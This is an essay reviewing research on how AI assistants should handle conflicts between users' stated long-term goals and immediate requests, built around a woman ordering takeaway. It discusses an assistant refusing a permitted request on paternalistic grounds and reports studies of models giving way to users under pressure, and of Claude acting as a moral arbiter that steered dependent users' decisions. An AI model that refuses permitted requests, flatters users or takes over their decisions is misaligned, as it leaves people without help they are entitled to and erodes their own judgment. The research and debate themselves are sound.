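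By those criteria, the AI's goals were better by more than two standard deviations. But people felt the goals were less their own, thought them less important and were less committed to them, each by more than one standard deviation. Two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

Chi and colleagues attribute this to psychological ownership, the feeling that a goal is one's own. In their analysis, differences in ownership fully accounted for the loss of motivation and partly accounted for the loss of action. The quality of the goals accounted for none of the lost motivation, including the lower commitment. But they randomly assigned who wrote the goals, not how much ownership people felt, so something else about writing one's own goals could be responsible. People who write their own may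 pick things they were already about to do, easier goals, or goals so vague that almost anything counts as acting on them.

The idea that effort creates attachment has support elsewhere. The researchers cite evidence that people value furniture more if they assembled it themselves, regardless of how well it turned out. The same effect may partly explain why Kim and colleagues' participants expressed satisfaction with the news feeds they had just put together.

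Helping people write their goals doesn't seem to do the same damage, judging by the chatbots that Schimpf and colleagues tested, which left the final wording to the user. Chi and colleagues also describe a study of career goals in which people made more progress over two weeks with an AI coach than with no help, but no more than with a written questionnaire with the same questions. In both cases, people still had to work out for themselves what they wanted.

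The loss of ownership was greatest among people who had little confidence in their ability to get things done. Chi and colleagues think such people are the most likely to ask an AI for help. Someone who has ordered takeaway on twenty of the last thirty evenings may well be one of them.

Suppose the woman said she wanted to stop ordering takeaway and cook, and her assistant turned this into "Cook at home four evenings a week until November 30, spending no more than $8 a meal." This goal is clearer and would make her lapses easy to count, but she never said four evenings, and she may not care about the $8. In the experiment, 53.4% of people with AI-written goals failed to act on at least two of them, compared with 27.2% of those who wrote their own. If she cooked twice in the first week, the assistant would have little reason to blame her willpower until it had asked whether she recognized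 the goal as her own.

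## Should an assistant side with the declared goal?

At half past seven the woman asks her assistant to order the noodles. Even if the assistant has concluded that her endorsed goal is probably to cook, it still has to decide how to respond.

The assistant could place the order. It could remind her that she wanted to cook and has food in the fridge, then do whatever she says. It could ask whether something has changed since the morning, or it could refuse. If she had set a lock on takeaway orders, it could enforce the lock.

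Her request is also a statement, so the assistant can't settle the matter by trusting her words over her actions. The request is newer and more specific than what she said in the morning, and the two may not conflict, since someone who wants to stop ordering takeaway can reasonably want it on one particular evening. The main reason to favor the morning statement is that she made it when there were no noodles to tempt her, but she was describing a goal then, whereas her request is an instruction.

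### Comply, remind or refuse

Let *p* be the chance that her request is a lapse, meaning that she would still endorse cooking tonight but is asking for noodles because her self-control has failed. This is lower than the chance that cooking is her goal, because she can have that goal and still have a good reason to skip tonight. Suppose the assistant is 69% sure that cooking is her goal, and thinks that 70% of such requests from a woman with that goal are lapses, while the rest have a good reason, such as a fever or a late meeting. Then *p* is about 0.48.

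The scores below are invented. They measure how much better or worse the evening goes for her than if the assistant had ordered without comment:

| | If it is a lapse | If it isn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind, then do as she says | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2*p* − 0.5 |
| Refuse | 4 | −6 | 10*p* − 6 |

A reminder sometimes gets her to cook, and at worst it irritates her. A refusal does more good during a lapse, but it leaves her without dinner if she is ill. With these scores, complying is best when *p* is below 0.25, reminding between 0.25 and about 0.69, and refusing above that. At 0.48, reminding scores 0.46 and refusing scores −1.2.

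Reminders do well here because they do little harm when the assistant is wrong. But they may become less effective with repetition. If she had heard the same reminder so often that it was worth only 0.3 during a lapse, it would never be the best option, and the assistant should comply when *p* is below 0.6 and refuse when it is above. The students who used the Intent Assistant complained about interruptions after a week.

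The score of 4 for refusing also depends on the refusal working. She can open the delivery app herself in under a minute, and then the assistant has only annoyed her. She may also stop telling it about her goals if saying "I want to cook" in the morning leads to an argument in the evening, and the assistant would then lose some of its best evidence about what she wants.

Asking her a question helps only if her answer could change what the assistant does. Suppose *p*, the probability that this is a lapse, is 0.5, and the assistant asks whether something has come up. She gives a good reason 80% of the time if this isn't a lapse, and an equally good-sounding one 20% of the time if it is. A reason then lowers *p* to 0.2, so the assistant should order, and the lack of one raises it to 0.8. But if she is good at making excuses and gives a reason in 60% of lapses, *p* becomes 0.43 with a reason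 and 0.67 without one. Reminding her is best in both cases, so the assistant might as well do that without asking first.

### Why confidence isn't enough

At a *p* of 0.9, refusing scores 3 and reminding scores 1.3. Many people would still object to the refusal, even if they agreed that she was having a lapse. The scores measure how the evening turns out, but not who decided it.

We could add that to the calculation by subtracting 3 points for the wrong of refusing without her permission, whether or not she is having a lapse. Refusing then scores 10*p* − 9, which is at most 1. Reminding scores 1.5 when *p* is 1, so refusing is never the best option, however sure the assistant is. This result depends on the stakes. If she asked the assistant to move her savings to a gambling site, stopping a lapse could be worth far more than 4, and the objection to overruling her might not outweigh it.

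*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the objection by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. This includes being able to set new goals later, and the paper lists an inability to change goals as one way of losing control. An assistant that refuses to order noodles may help the woman achieve her morning goal, but it makes that goal harder for her to replace.

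Refusing scores better if she has given permission in advance. Suppose that on Sunday she told the assistant to refuse takeaway orders on weeknights unless she was ill. Refusing on Monday then doesn't overrule her, so the 3 points for overruling her no longer apply. A mistaken refusal also does less harm, say 2 points instead of 6, because she has allowed for illness and could keep a frozen dinner for other emergencies. Refusing now scores 6*p* − 2, which beats reminding whenever *p* is above 0.375. If *p* is 0.48, the assistant should therefore refuse if she has given that instruction and remind her if she hasn't, although its evidence about that night is the same in both cases.

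### An assistant that people can ask to challenge them

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to make this kind of permission easy to give. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. Anderson and colleagues think this training works well for code or summaries, where people can judge the result at once, but badly for advice about how to live, because it rewards replies that please people during the conversation. They argue that companies should offer at least one widely available opt-in mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being.

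Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. A concierge would order the noodles, while a coach might point out that she wanted to cook tonight and that the vegetables won't last until the weekend. The coach would have to give its reason briefly, without moralizing, and base that reason on her stated goals or on evidence. She could overrule it, change the goal or switch to another role.

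The override is their main answer to the charge of paternalism, but it also makes the coach a weak commitment device. Like SwitchTube's Focus mode, the coach would probably help most on evenings when she had lost sight of her goal.

Anderson and colleagues also want the assistant to look for patterns over time. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good reply once, but after several weeks of such replies she may have put off looking honestly at the relationship. They suggest the assistant could point out the pattern and ask whether she wants a different kind of help. In the takeaway case, the assistant could mention on Friday that this was the fifth order of the week, which would probably annoy her less than a reminder every night.

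Training such a mode requires a measure of success beyond the user's immediate approval. The easiest proposed option is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as offering sympathy without agreeing. A developer could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest option is to follow up with people days or weeks later and favor the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

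The follow-ups would be better evidence than a rating at half past seven, but, as before, a coach could do well by these measures without helping the person. Anderson and colleagues include less regret and steady progress toward goals among the outcomes they suggest. A coach trained on progress might have kept Emily, the reluctant chemist, in her laboratory for years. One trained to reduce regret could succeed by persuading people that they had nothing to regret. Broader questionnaires about life satisfaction, which they also recommend, would catch some of these failures, though the effect of a single dinner would be hard to detect in the answers.

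The paper concedes that follow-ups are hard to do well and raise privacy concerns, and that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, since default settings and labels can still steer people. A company that offers a choice between "coach" and "concierge" makes one sound more admirable. The paper argues for an opt-in mode but doesn't test one, so it gives no evidence that people would choose it or be better off with it.

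### When she says she never wanted to cook

The woman might respond to a reminder by disowning the goal. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses what an AI adviser should do in such cases. The adviser Lang describes is meant to help people live by their own values, so it keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be. When she rejects the second model, the adviser can stick to it, which Lang calls dropping anchor, or go by whatever she now says, which he calls chasing the horizon.

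He gives three possible explanations for the rejection. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed, or she may be denying a goal she still has, through weakness of will or poor self-knowledge. "I never cared about cooking" suggests a misunderstanding, and "I don't care about it any more" suggests a change, but someone denying a goal she still has could say either.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks the user what has changed and how she felt when it reminded her of the goal. It might also ask whether earlier goals had seemed too demanding before she met them. The more sudden, important and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser should expect. It must also be able to explain its own doubts. The user has to give the adviser reason to believe that her goal has changed, but she doesn't have to prove that the new goal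 is a good one.

Her feelings are some evidence. Lang suggests that a sense of having betrayed herself points to akrasia, while a sense that the old goal has become foreign to her points to a real change. He acknowledges that neither is conclusive, citing Huck Finn. The adviser should start by supporting the view she has endorsed after deliberating, but other evidence can outweigh that view. If the evidence doesn't point either way, the adviser should leave its models as they are for now.

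In Lang's proposal, the adviser holds people to account by declining to revise its model of them without good reason, but it doesn't veto their choices. This suggests that in the takeaway case, the assistant can order the noodles and still list cooking among her goals. It would then respect her instruction without treating it as proof that she had changed her mind, and she wouldn't have to persuade the assistant to place the order.

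Half past seven in the evening is a bad time for this kind of discussion. A tired woman may give up and eat toast, while one who is good at rationalizing may talk herself out of a goal she still holds. Lang says future work should consider people who have little self-insight or a limited capacity for long discussions, and before dinner that describes most people to some extent. The assistant could order the noodles now and raise the question at breakfast.

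A user's goal can also include limits on how hard she wants to pursue it. Lang gives the example of someone who wants to lose 20 pounds, but not in a single month by any means necessary. If the woman wants to cook more but doesn't want to feel guilty about food, an assistant that nags her into cooking serves only half of her goal.

Lang also considers the objection that the adviser could create the values it claims to describe. People tend to trust machines more than they should. If the adviser tells a woman that deep down she loves cooking, she may believe it and start acting accordingly, making the claim true. He expects the danger to be greatest for people who are isolated or impressionable and who consult the adviser constantly. He suggests that advisers should influence people as little as possible by default, for example by keeping to factual claims in neutral wording.

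He adds that advertisers, friends and family already influence people's values, often without their consent. That is true, but a noodle advertiser doesn't claim to know who she really wants to be. Kanwal and Tran treat influence on people's preferences as unavoidable, and say it should be influence that people endorse on reflection, within limits that prevent manipulation. By that standard, the assistant can mention the vegetables, but it would be manipulative to make up a claim that everyone else in her building is cooking tonight.

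### People who hand over the decision

An assistant that speaks for people's long-term goals could end up choosing those goals for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers regard someone as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, for instance by looking for users who left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. AI models rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe.

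Each of the three kinds of distortion was rated severe in only between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some of the worst, Claude acted as a moral arbiter, calling users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them, without helping the users work out what they wanted from a relationship. Other users followed its instructions in nearly every part of life. One group of highly dependent users asked it things like whether to shower or eat first.

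The 8% is not a rate of harm. The AI ratings were usually within one level of human ratings, but on a four-point scale, a one-level error can mean confusing a mild case with a moderate one. The researchers found clear signs that someone had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of all conversations. Typically, the person had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so.

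These people had mostly asked for Claude's verdicts, and they seldom pushed back. This weakens the defense that people can choose whether to have a coach, since those who want one most may be the most willing to give up their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than usual. A company therefore couldn't tell from ratings alone whether its coach was helping people or taking over.

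Sharma and colleagues don't consider deferring to an AI bad in itself. By their definition, a lock that holds the woman to a goal she really has could empower her, but one that enforces Anthropic's idea of a healthy dinner would make her less empowered, even if she was grateful for it.

### Whether assistants hold firm

An assistant can also give up on a person's goal too easily. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built a test called GoalPref-Bench from 250 scenarios written by the language model GPT-4o. In each scenario, a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. For example, a person needs to keep to a budget but wants reasons to buy something.

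Another model, Qwen3 235B, played both the adviser and the user for ten rounds. As the user, it was instructed to seek reassurance, ask for shortcuts and resist any advice that took effort. As the adviser, it was instructed to help the user reach the goal, but its instructions also included reasons why an agreeable answer would be tempting. After each round, a third model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether the adviser had started to favor the preference over the goal.

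The odds that the adviser would give way rose by about 42% with each round of the conversation. Giving it a description of the user's personality and circumstances made no clear difference. When the user also argued from her own experiences and feelings, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with ordinary arguments. The woman is much more likely to tell her assistant about her terrible day than to argue that vegetables aren't nutritious, so she would be using the kind of argument that worked best.

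Only that one model took the goal test, but Kelley and Riedl compared nine models on other tasks. When answering personal questions, eight of the nine were more likely to challenge the user's view of the problem if they had a description of her. In debates, a description generally made the models more open to her opinion. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, since people expect an adviser to question them more than a friend would. If they are right, asking an assistant to act as a coach could lead it to use its information about the user to challenge her rather than agree with her.

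GoalPref-Bench tests persistence more than judgment. The simulated users are instructed to keep wanting to reach their goals, so the adviser is wrong whenever it gives way. Real people sometimes change their minds, and they often explain why by talking about their lives. The woman too would argue from personal experience if her mother had gone into hospital that afternoon, and an assistant that kept recommending the vegetables would score well on this test. A better benchmark would include people with good reasons to abandon their goals and penalize an adviser that held firm against them. It would also need human judges for at least some cases, since an AI judge may have the same bias as the adviser about what a good answer sounds like.

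### Whose interests the assistant serves

The assistant's maker also has a financial interest in what the woman does. If it earns a commission on deliveries, it profits when the assistant decides that she has changed her mind. If it earns more the longer she talks, it profits from a long discussion of her goals. Neither source of income gives it much reason to help her cook for herself without much discussion.

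Lawyers have long dealt with similar conflicts. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward the person they serve. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that such duties are useful when one side has more power or expertise and the other can't spell out in advance everything it wants done. The woman's morning statement has this gap, since it doesn't cover evenings when she comes home exhausted. A fiduciary would fill it by considering her interests, not its own.

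Benthall and Shekman propose that fiduciary duties might require an AI assistant to avoid conflicts of interest, disclose possible ones, make its objectives transparent and ask for the user's input when appropriate. The law on this is unsettled, and fiduciary duties don't automatically give an assistant a right to refuse. The duties they list for existing professions include carrying out an investor's instructions as well as possible and getting a patient's informed consent. An assistant that followed those examples would give the woman its honest opinion and then usually order the noodles.

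Users also need some way to know which interests an assistant serves. Anderson and colleagues want companies to state what each mode is optimized for and to repeat their well-being tests after every major update. A published policy is useful but doesn't guarantee the assistant will follow it. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals. Companies also face opposing complaints from users. Anderson and colleagues recall that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its model too flattering, and that users complained again when its assistant became cold.

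### Locks and self-binding directives

The best human precedent for a lock is the self-binding directive in psychiatry. A person with an illness such as bipolar disorder asks, while she is well, to be treated during a future episode even if she refuses treatment then. Like the woman's morning statement, the directive sets an earlier judgment against a later one.

Kanwal and Tran note that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness by asking whether the person has the capacity to decide. Someone in a severe manic episode may be unable to understand or weigh what she is refusing, but a woman who is tired, hungry and tempted can still understand what it means to order noodles. An assistant therefore can't justify overruling her by comparing her to patients who have lost that capacity.

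It can still borrow the form of the directive, in which the person says in advance what should happen and under what conditions. "Refuse takeaway orders before nine on weeknights" is a better instruction than "Refuse when I'm being weak" because the assistant needs only a clock to follow the first, while the second leaves the decision to the assistant and its estimate of *p*. A directive for psychiatric treatment requires somebody to judge whether the person is ill enough for it to apply, and that judgment needs safeguards because a mistake could mean treating her against her will for no good reason. A lock on takeaway orders can avoid most of this if the user chooses a trigger that requires no judgment.

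She also needs a way out. The phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested usually took a day to change, and the same delay would work here. She could choose to abandon the goal at any time, as Chin and colleagues' idea of control requires, but the change wouldn't take effect in the few minutes when the noodles were most tempting. The lock should also expire after a month or so unless she renews it, so that she isn't held to a goal she has forgotten.

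Even a good lock on takeaway orders will sometimes apply on the wrong evening. If she says she feels faint and the vegetables have gone off, the assistant can't check either claim, but it should still order the noodles, because wrongly leaving her without food is much worse than letting her have one more takeaway. It should then ask her at breakfast whether she wants to keep the lock.
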